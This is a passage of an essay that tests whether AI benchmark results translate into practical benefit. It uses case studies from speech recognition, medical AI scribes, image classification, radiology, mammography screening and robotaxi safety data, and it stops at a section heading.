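An optimist who expects abundance because of AI's record needs high test scores to lead to practical benefits. More accurate transcripts have to save people time, and more accurate readings of scans have to find disease earlier or at lower cost. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the promise shown in the laboratory not to carry over to the clinic or office. This disagreement is a crux, a question whose answer would change the mind of someone on at least one side. Speech recognition and image classification are good test cases because researchers announced human parity on a famous benchmark for each about ten years ago, and people have since tried both on work that the benchmarks didn't cover.

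### Parity on the telephone

Microsoft researchers claimed in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) that their system matched human accuracy in transcribing ordinary conversation. They tested it on two sets of recorded American telephone calls. In the Switchboard calls, strangers discuss a set topic, and in the CallHome calls, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. To measure human performance, the researchers added the recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription firm without comment. The professionals got 5.9% of the words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, while the machine got 5.8% and 11.0% wrong.

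IBM researchers suspected that people could do better. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, hired three transcribers with good records, let them listen several times and had a fourth person check their work. The best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's own system had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, so it came close to the best transcriber on Switchboard but was far behind on CallHome.

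In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Microsoft's Stolcke and Droppo (2017) replied that they had wanted to know how well professionals do on an ordinary working day. They added that human error would fall further if more transcribers conferred, and that there was no obvious number at which to stop. In *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, published a few months after IBM's paper, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, which matched that of IBM's best transcriber.

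Microsoft's and IBM's figures for human transcribers are both valid. A business thinking of replacing its transcription firm should look at Microsoft's, and a court that needs the best possible record should look at IBM's. The difference between the two sets of calls is more informative.

### How a change of callers changes the score

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. IBM trained its speech recognition system on 1,960 hours of calls in the Switchboard style and only 15 hours of CallHome, which contains casual talk among relatives. The system's error rate rose by 87%, from 5.5% on Switchboard to 10.3% on CallHome, while the best human transcriber's rose by only a third.

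Suppose a company uses IBM's system on its own calls, and 90% of them resemble Switchboard while 10% resemble CallHome. The expected error rates are:

- Machine: 0.9 × 5.5 + 0.1 × 10.3 = 6.0%
- Transcriber: 0.9 × 5.1 + 0.1 × 6.8 = 5.3%

The company then starts a service for families, and 80% of its calls become casual:

- Machine: 0.2 × 5.5 + 0.8 × 10.3 = 9.3%
- Transcriber: 0.2 × 5.1 + 0.8 × 6.8 = 6.5%

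The software has not changed, but it now makes about 45% more errors than a person, up from about 13% more. The company could not have predicted this from the published Switchboard score.

Saon and colleagues also pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appeared in the training data, so the machine might have memorised their voices. Stolcke and Droppo found that their system did worse on the four new speakers, with 7.5% errors against 5.9%. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, also did worse on those four, with 7.7% against 6.0%, so the four were probably hard to understand. Four speakers are too few to rule out memorisation, but the comparison weakens the simplest reason for dismissing the score.

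### Speakers the benchmarks left out

Commercial transcription services had more trouble. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, matching the recordings by the speaker's age and gender. On average, the services got 35% of the words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's product did best, with error rates of 27% and 15%, less than four years after its research system had an error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard. The recordings and software were different, but both of the product's error rates were higher than a customer who had read about human parity would have expected.

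Average error rates understate the difference in usefulness. If a transcript is useless when more than half its words are wrong, then 23% of the Black speakers' recordings produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

The researchers then looked for the cause of the gap. Nearly all the words both groups used were in the services' vocabularies, and publicly available language models predicted the Black speakers' sentences slightly better than the white speakers'. The gap was also just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. These results suggest that the problem lies in the part of the software that matches sounds, and therefore in training data with too few of the relevant accents. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used fewer features of African American English, their error rate was close to that of white Californians.

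Speech recognition has improved since. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a public ranking that covered 86 systems by March 2026. The best system had an average error rate of 5.42% on short English recordings of meetings, company earnings calls, speeches and audiobooks. The lowest error rate on long recordings was 7.32%. A free Nvidia model with a 6.05% error rate on the short recordings can transcribe an hour of speech in about one second. These results support the optimists' first two premises, rising ability and falling prices, for speech recognition.

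The gaps between accents have been slower to close. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 well-known systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. For each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that the systems handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points. It narrowed significantly over the four years in only two sets. In one of those, which covers accents of the British Isles, it widened again with each of the latest releases.

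One accent's error rate rose by 65 points between one system and the next. The two systems came from different companies, and Meta had built the later one mainly to cover more languages, so the rise did not leave users of the earlier system worse off. It does show how little attention developers pay to such accents when they pursue another goal. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 benchmark evaluations in the technical reports for these systems, and only 12 took any account of accents.

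Bigger models alone may not solve this. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, examined two features of the dialect in more than 10,000 utterances: leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", and shortening the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test". Leaving out the verb raised the error rate across the whole utterance, while the shortened ending mostly affected the word itself. Larger or better-trained versions of the same model made fewer errors overall, but the effect of the two features did not consistently shrink.

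The problem extends beyond transcription. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports tests of voice systems that answer spoken questions directly. In those tests, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of comprehension questions correctly in a General American voice and 88.1% in a Mandarin-accented one. Both scores are high, but the error rate nearly doubled, from 6.2% to 11.9%. That is about the same ratio Koenecke and her colleagues found between Black and white speakers six years earlier.

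An optimist can fairly say that speech recognition serves a speaker with a strong accent better now than in 2015, and that an unequal benefit is still a benefit. The record gives less support to the idea that engineers will find and fix faults as use spreads. Researchers documented this fault in a prominent journal in 2020, it involved no loss of human control, and the remedy, more varied training data, was known from the start. LeCun's analogy with jet engines depends on engineers noticing when an engine fails, but they notice a failed transcript only if their tests include the people whose speech the software gets wrong.

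### Words that nobody spoke

OpenAI's Whisper makes a different kind of error. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI advertised it as having near "human level robustness and accuracy", but more than a dozen engineers and researchers said it was prone to making up whole sentences.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happened. They ran 13,140 short interview recordings through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023 and looked for text that changed between the runs. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented passages. One speaker said that somebody had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful because they described violence, made up facts about people or imitated an authority such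 as a newsreader.

Inventing words in a few recordings hardly changes the word error rate. Suppose a recogniser transcribes 1,000 recordings of 14 words each and adds 15 invented words to each of 14 recordings. Those 210 extra words, out of 14,000, raise the error rate by 1.5 points. Another recogniser could add the same 1.5 points by occasionally writing "a" for "the", and a doctor reading the transcripts would much prefer those errors.

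Silence seems to be one cause of the invented text. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and their recordings contained much longer pauses. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of their transcripts and 1.2% of the others. The researchers suspect that Whisper's design, which resembles a chatbot's, also contributes. It predicts each word partly from the words before it, so it can continue fluently when the audio contains no useful information.

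Whisper had improved a great deal by December 2023. In the spring, about five in six transcripts of the 187 worst recordings had contained invented text, but by December only 12 of the 187 did. The researchers also ran these recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That conclusion was a little hasty, because they had picked the recordings on which Whisper failed, and other systems might fail on different ones.

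More recent tests suggest that speech recognisers other than Whisper also produce text when no one is speaking. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), researchers played noise-only files to four of these, which produced text for between 25% and 36% of the files. The researchers' own system, which they trained to detect when the signal is too uncertain, reduced this to 4.5%. Whisper still has the fault on silent or wordless audio. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a finding that Whisper's large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of clips without speech. The fault can also spread, because developers have trained other recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out.

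These tests are deliberately hard, and ordinary recordings contain mostly speech. But medical consultations include many pauses while the doctor examines the patient or looks something up.

### Do AI scribes save doctors time?

Medical note-taking is one of the best tests of whether good transcription is beneficial. An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it using speech recognition, and uses a language model to draft a clinical note, which the doctor reviews and signs.

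AI scribes performed very well in staged consultations. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that in simulated primary care visits, notes took up 36.3% of the visit when clinicians wrote them by hand and 11.2% when they used a scribe, a 69% reduction.

Time savings in real clinics have been much smaller. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use Microsoft's DAX, Nabla, or their usual routine. The trial covered 72,000 patient visits. Doctors with Nabla cut their documentation time by nearly 10% compared with the control group, according to 24x7. eMarketer's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* puts that saving at 23 seconds a note. DAX saved 5 seconds, which could easily have been chance.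 A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would save less than eight minutes with Nabla.

Part of the reason is that the doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, and the trial rightly counted every visit. If all of Nabla's saving came from the visits in which doctors used it, it saved more than a minute in each, which is respectable but still far from 69%.

The doctors did report feeling better. On a task-load scale from 0 to 400, the DAX group's score fell by 39.9 points relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 71.9), according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reports a fall of 31.7 points for Nabla. DAX saved almost no time, yet it seems to have relieved doctors at least as much as Nabla. Perhaps correcting a draft is less tiring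 than remembering a conversation at the end of the day, even if it takes as long. But the doctors knew which group they were in, and people who have just received a new tool may report feeling better for that reason alone. The trial was also short and took place at a single medical centre, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

A second randomised trial introduced scribes to groups of clinicians at different times and compared those who had them with those still waiting. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that exhaustion fell, as did documentation time, by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day. Professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden* pooled the evidence on time and found a modest average saving, with an uncertainty range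 from a large saving to a moderate loss.

Weaker studies tend to give more impressive numbers. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but it had no control group. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* includes an example that shows why this matters. Among 3,442 doctors with scribes, the average time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes, a saving of 30 seconds. But it also fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among doctors without scribes, so only about 12 seconds of the saving is attributable to the scribes.

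AI scribes have improved doctors' working days, but they have not yet saved enough time to give patients much more access to care. TUN's *AI Scribes Ease Doctors’ Paperwork, Modestly Cut EHR Time* reports that clinicians at five American hospitals spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a multisite study in which clinicians with scribes fitted in about one extra visit every two weeks.

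### From ImageNet to other pictures

Image classification programs matched human accuracy earlier than speech recognition programs did. In the ImageNet contest, programs labelled photographs using 1,000 categories, over a hundred of them breeds of dog. When Hinton and his students won in 2012, the correct label was missing from their network's top five guesses for about 15% of images, against 26% for the runner-up. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy then practised on several hundred images, labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% wrong by the same measure. In February 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94%, and by 2017 the winning rate was below 2.5%.

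"Human parity" here meant matching one man who had to learn to tell similar terriers apart. Another person, who had practised less, got 12% wrong. The result didn't show that machines saw as well as people do, because the contest tested knowledge of dog breeds that most people with excellent sight don't have.

To test how much of the success depended on the particular pictures, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new set of photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, a loss equal to roughly five years of progress.

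The networks' ranking hardly changed on the new test, and each point of improvement on the old test had brought slightly more than a point on the new one. If researchers had just spent years tuning their networks to the old test, the scores of the top networks should have fallen furthest. Logan Engstrom and colleagues showed in 2020 that most of the fall came from a subtle bias in how Recht's team had selected pictures, which made the new set harder than intended. After correcting for this, they put the unexplained fall at about 3.6 points. So progress on ImageNet was real, even if the scores were fragile. Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues also trained five people to label the images, and they did equally well on both sets, while every network did worse on the new one.

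In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet instead of from ImageNet's labels. It scored 76.2% on the original ImageNet test, the same as a standard network trained on ImageNet. On sketches of the same objects, CLIP got 60% right and the standard network 25%. On photographs of household objects in odd positions, the figures were 72% and 33%. Two systems with the same benchmark score could perform very differently in use, and broader training data removed much of the loss. This supports optimism more than the record on accents does, where developers also had huge amounts of data but much of it came from the same kinds of speaker.

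### Radiologists after Hinton's forecast

In medicine, a shift in the data can be hard to notice. John Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, it scored the sick patient higher 93% of the time. At a third hospital, this fell to 82%. They also found that a network could tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common at one of the first two hospital systems than at the other, so recognising where an X-ray came from helped to predict pneumonia at those two but not elsewhere.

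Two years earlier, Hinton had told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The ten years have now passed. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American diagnostic radiology training programmes were offering a record 1,208 places that year. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, 48% higher than in 2015.

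Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His forecast about ability came true on some narrow tasks. It failed as advice to students, mostly because analyzing images is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites research in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI halved the time they need for images, the same staff could do about 22% more work. If AI eliminated that time, they could do about 56% more, and the demand for scans has been growing.

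Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about software in another profession, and in radiology a ten-year record supports it. But the record can't show that radiologists are safe from every future system. A machine that could also talk to patients, choose the right scan and take responsibility for the result would affect the other 64%.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand has far too few specialists to examine everyone at risk. Google built a network that detects the damage in photographs of the eye with over 90% accuracy. The network takes a few minutes, whereas patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read the photographs.

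Emma Beede and colleagues at Google watched nurses use the system at 11 clinics and reported their findings in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). Of the first 1,838 images, the system rejected 21% as too poor to judge. Many clinics couldn't darken a room properly, so their photographs were worse than those used to train the network. When the system rejected a picture, the nurse had to send the patient to a specialist at a hospital, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. For some patients that meant an extra day off work. Slow internet connections also made patients wait longer.

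The rejections were a safeguard, because a network that guessed would have given everybody a result but missed some of the disease. But patients bore the cost, such as a missed day's wages, which no accuracy score would have included.

The network did well when the photographs were good enough. Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported in 2022 that, among more than 7,600 patients in the wider Thai programme, it caught 91% of the cases that threatened the patient's sight. Specialists who reviewed the same pictures caught 85%, with about the same rate of false alarms. The network from California had remained accurate in Thailand. The problems were the lighting, the connections and the rule about rejected pictures, all of which people can change without inventing anything.

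### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that a high test score can lead to a practical benefit comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues at Lund University randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to either this routine or screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10.

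| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and hardly any more false alarms. This doesn't prove that women benefited, because some small cancers would never have caused any trouble, and finding those leads only to unnecessary treatment. So the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings. These are often aggressive, and many were missed at the previous screening. If the extra detections had all been harmless tumours, the number of interval cancers should not have changed.

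The team published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a rate 12% lower. With so few cases, chance could explain the difference, and the results are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, which was its aim. It did not establish whether fewer women will die, and it tested one product in one country with experienced radiologists. Still, equally good screening with 44% fewer readings is valuable to a health service, especially one that can't find enough radiologists.

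This success strongly supports the optimists' third premise, that cheap ability will produce what is scarce. It also came eleven years after a neural network beat Karpathy on ImageNet, about the pace Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

### Who checks the result, and who is liable

The Swedish hospitals saved as much as they did because they dropped one of two human checks for most women. Doctors in the American clinics still had to read every note. Once accuracy is high, the amount of human checking required can affect the saving more than accuracy does.

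Suppose a doctor takes four minutes to write a note and 90 seconds to read an AI draft, and one draft in four needs another two minutes of correction. With AI drafts, a note then takes two minutes on average, half the original time. If a better model reduces the faulty drafts to one in twenty, the average falls to 96 seconds. An 80% drop in the error rate therefore saves the doctor only 24 more seconds per note. The 90 seconds of reading will remain until someone decides that the drafts don't need to be read.

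Whoever makes that decision has to consider who will be liable for mistakes. A doctor who signs a note is responsible for any invented symptom in it, so she has good reason to keep checking the notes. In 2018 American regulators authorised a system, then called IDx-DR, that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor looking at the picture. In this case the maker accepts liability for the system's errors and insures itself against them. Few companies will do that unless they know how often their product fails on the patients it will be used on, and a benchmark based on other patients can't measure that.

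Having a person review an AI's output doesn't guarantee that its errors will be caught either. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Even for the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to about 45%. People who learn to trust a system that is usually right may stop catching the errors they are there to catch.

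An optimist should therefore expect a high score to carry over where the people and equipment resemble those in the test, the tested task makes up much of the job, and someone has measured the errors well enough to justify removing a check and take responsibility for the results. Breast screening in Sweden met these conditions, largely because a public health service ran a trial of more than 100,000 women before changing its routine. Speech recognition spread much faster and with much less testing, and the people most affected by its errors had no say in whether it was good enough to use.

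## Can a risky system be made safe in use? Autonomous driving

A bad transcript may waste a doctor's time, but a driving error can kill someone who never chose to use the technology. Driving is therefore a harder test of the idea that people can put a dangerous machine into use and make it safe as they learn. LeCun's comparison with jet engines rests on that idea, as does OpenAI's practice of releasing models in stages. The main safeguards for cars are testing, release in a few places at first, compulsory crash reports, and recalls. If injuries had risen as robotaxis spread and regulators had been unable to stop the increase, optimists who rely on safeguards would have lost one of their best examples. If the cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, that is evidence against the view that competing companies can't handle a dangerous technology responsibly.

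Nearly all the useful evidence comes from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Its cars are at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, meaning they drive without human supervision but only in certain areas and conditions. Ordinary buyers can get Level 2 systems, which need a driver who stays alert and ready to take over. Nobody has built a Level 5 car, which could drive itself anywhere.

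### Counting the same kind of crash

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Comparing these reports directly with police statistics would be misleading, because until 2025 companies had to report even a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park, whereas human drivers report only about half of their crashes to anyone.

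The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, tried to make the two sets of figures comparable. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that its researchers took the reports companies had filed from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, as well as incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no crash had occurred. They then read the description of each remaining crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted crashes in which an airbag went off and excluded those in which somebody complained of pain but left the scene.

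Only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes passed this test. Of these, 64 happened during the roughly 50 million miles that Waymos drove without a human driver. Human drivers in the same places and years would have had about 200 police-reported crashes over that distance, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

The first figure depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. If they had counted every report, and the same 22% share applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, Waymo would have had about 290 crashes and a rate some 45% higher than the human one. The injury figure is more reassuring because whether a crash hurt someone is less open to dispute than whether a driver would have reported it.

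The kinds of crash also fit the conclusion that the cars drive well. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS announcement, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often than human-driven cars. Constant monitoring of the road can keep a car from hitting the vehicle in front, but does little to prevent the driver behind from hitting it.

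The IIHS researchers were less satisfied with the data than with the cars. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often the other companies' cars crash. As fleets grow, it will also become impossible to read every crash description by hand. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

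### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a larger and more recent comparison, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%.

The human figure comes from police records in the areas where Waymo operates. The company's analysts count only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo uses, leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes. They also raise the human rate because they assume that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

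The number of crashes avoided follows from the rates. Through December 2025, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles with 0.71 injury crashes per million, against 3.90 for people:

170.7 × (3.90 − 0.71) = 544 fewer injury crashes

By June 2026 the total had reached 841. Waymo's mileage had grown by 59% in six months and its injury rate had not risen, as one would hope if the company were expanding carefully enough.

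These totals assume that a person would otherwise have driven every mile that a Waymo drove, so they are not an exact count of injuries prevented. A passenger who would otherwise have taken the train adds a car to the road. But at these rates, a Waymo could drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced without increasing injury crashes, so extra trips are unlikely to cancel the benefit.

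The two analyses differ most in San Francisco and Austin:

| | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–24 | Waymo: injury crashes, through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |
| All cities | 68% fewer | 82% fewer |

Waymo had barely started in Austin by the end of 2024, so the IIHS figure is based on very few crashes. San Francisco is harder to explain. The columns measure different things, but the human benchmark also matters. Waymo's injury rate is nearly the same in San Francisco (0.67) as in Phoenix (0.56), but its estimate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco (6.71 against 1.95). The 90% figure therefore depends largely on how dangerous human driving is on the particular streets Waymo uses. I trust the direction of these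 results more than their exact size.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, which makes its safety record look worse. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In one, an SUV driver tried to go around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

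However, Waymo's comparison leaves out any crash in which nothing touched its car. The same rule applies to human drivers in police records, but it could still favour Waymo if robotaxis stop in awkward places more often than people do. They may then contribute to more crashes between other vehicles, which neither set of figures would include.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, roughly 3 instead of 58. It has not driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths to be statistically meaningful, so it does not report one.

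A simple rule shows why so much driving is necessary. If a fleet averages r deaths per mile, the chance that it drives N miles without a death is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. So if a fleet has driven N miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/N. After 100 million miles without a death, the rate could still be as high as 3 per 100 million miles.

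Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* puts road deaths at about 100 a day. That is roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive more than 260 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made the same calculation with a slightly lower death rate in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, and got 275 million miles. They pointed out that a hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people would take billions of miles.

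Waymo has now driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock required, but not without a death. Its cars have been involved in at least three fatal crashes:

- In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker* calls this the first fatal crash involving a car with nobody in it.
- In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn and letting a pedestrian cross. According to Boing Boing's *waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in tempe arizona* (2025), another vehicle then struck the motorcyclist and drove away.
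- In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports.

By these accounts, all three crashes began with someone else's driving. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe in 2018, but it had a safety driver on board.

The first two Waymo crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles. If they are the only fatal ones, the rate is about 0.7 per 100 million miles, but with so few events the true rate could be from 0.1 to 2.7. That range includes both a large improvement on human drivers and a rate more than twice the national average. The national figure includes every death, whoever was to blame, so it would be unfair to compare it with only the deaths caused by a Waymo's own driving. That count would be zero, and the 3/N rule would put the upper limit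 of the rate at 1.1. The national figure also covers fast rural roads where Waymo doesn't operate.

Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the company's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. A company's simulation of its own product is weaker evidence than miles on the road. The fall in serious injuries is a better reason to expect fewer deaths, though it doesn't prove there will be fewer.

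### Repairs that did not hold

Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that December. A recall for a fault like this means sending out new software, and Waymo said it had already updated every affected car by mid-November. A year later, in November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the violations happened after the update.

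This shows that the fault persisted after a repair that the company had described as complete. The update may still have helped, since Waymo drove much more in the following year than in the few months before, and schools had started watching for violations.

The same thing happened with roadworks. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and suspended them in May 2026 after several safety incidents. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). After freeway rides resumed, three Waymos entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic.

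On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The company must show its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, where California's order didn't apply. The freeway halt in California was the second there in a year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

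Two more recalls followed that month. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they covered the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars failing to stay stopped when a police officer directing traffic had signalled them to wait. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo was still working on a remedy for the first problem, while one report said it had already sent out an update for the second.

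Waymo said that the incidents on Highway 101 caused no collisions or injuries. Regulators therefore acted on a warning rather than waiting for a death. Because they could withdraw permission for freeways alone, they let the service continue on city streets, where it had a good record. Limited release worked as it should in this case. The recalls are less encouraging, because the June repair evidently didn't solve the problem.

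The freeway incidents are also an example of distribution shift. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, so its favorable results over 271 million miles could not be used to predict how the cars would behave at a closed lane on Highway 101.

### Cruise and Tesla

Waymo's record comes from a service that survived. Its main rival, General Motors' Cruise, was running a regular driverless service in San Francisco in 2023. That October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. General Motors halted the service, then closed it for good in December 2024.

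Cruise's collapse can support optimism or pessimism. Regulators stopped its fleet within weeks and its owner lost billions of dollars, which gave every other company a strong reason to be careful and honest. But the reporting rules depend on companies telling the truth, and Cruise's managers were least forthcoming at the most important time. The IIHS researchers counted 50 police-reportable Cruise crashes but, without the mileage, could not tell whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than Waymo's.

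Tesla's robotaxi service is smaller than its publicity suggests. It began in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each monitored by an employee in the front passenger seat. Brooks (2026) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that Tesla had reported at least seven accidents by October 2025. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised 500 cars in Austin by the end of 2025, then cut the target to about 60. In December 2025 there were confusing reports that some cars were driving without a monitor, though those carrying paying customers still had one. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla's robotaxis still had a human driver inside or following in another car. Brooks is a harsh critic of Tesla, but the company publishes no mileage that would let anyone check its safety as the IIHS checked Waymo's.

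### What the forecasters promised

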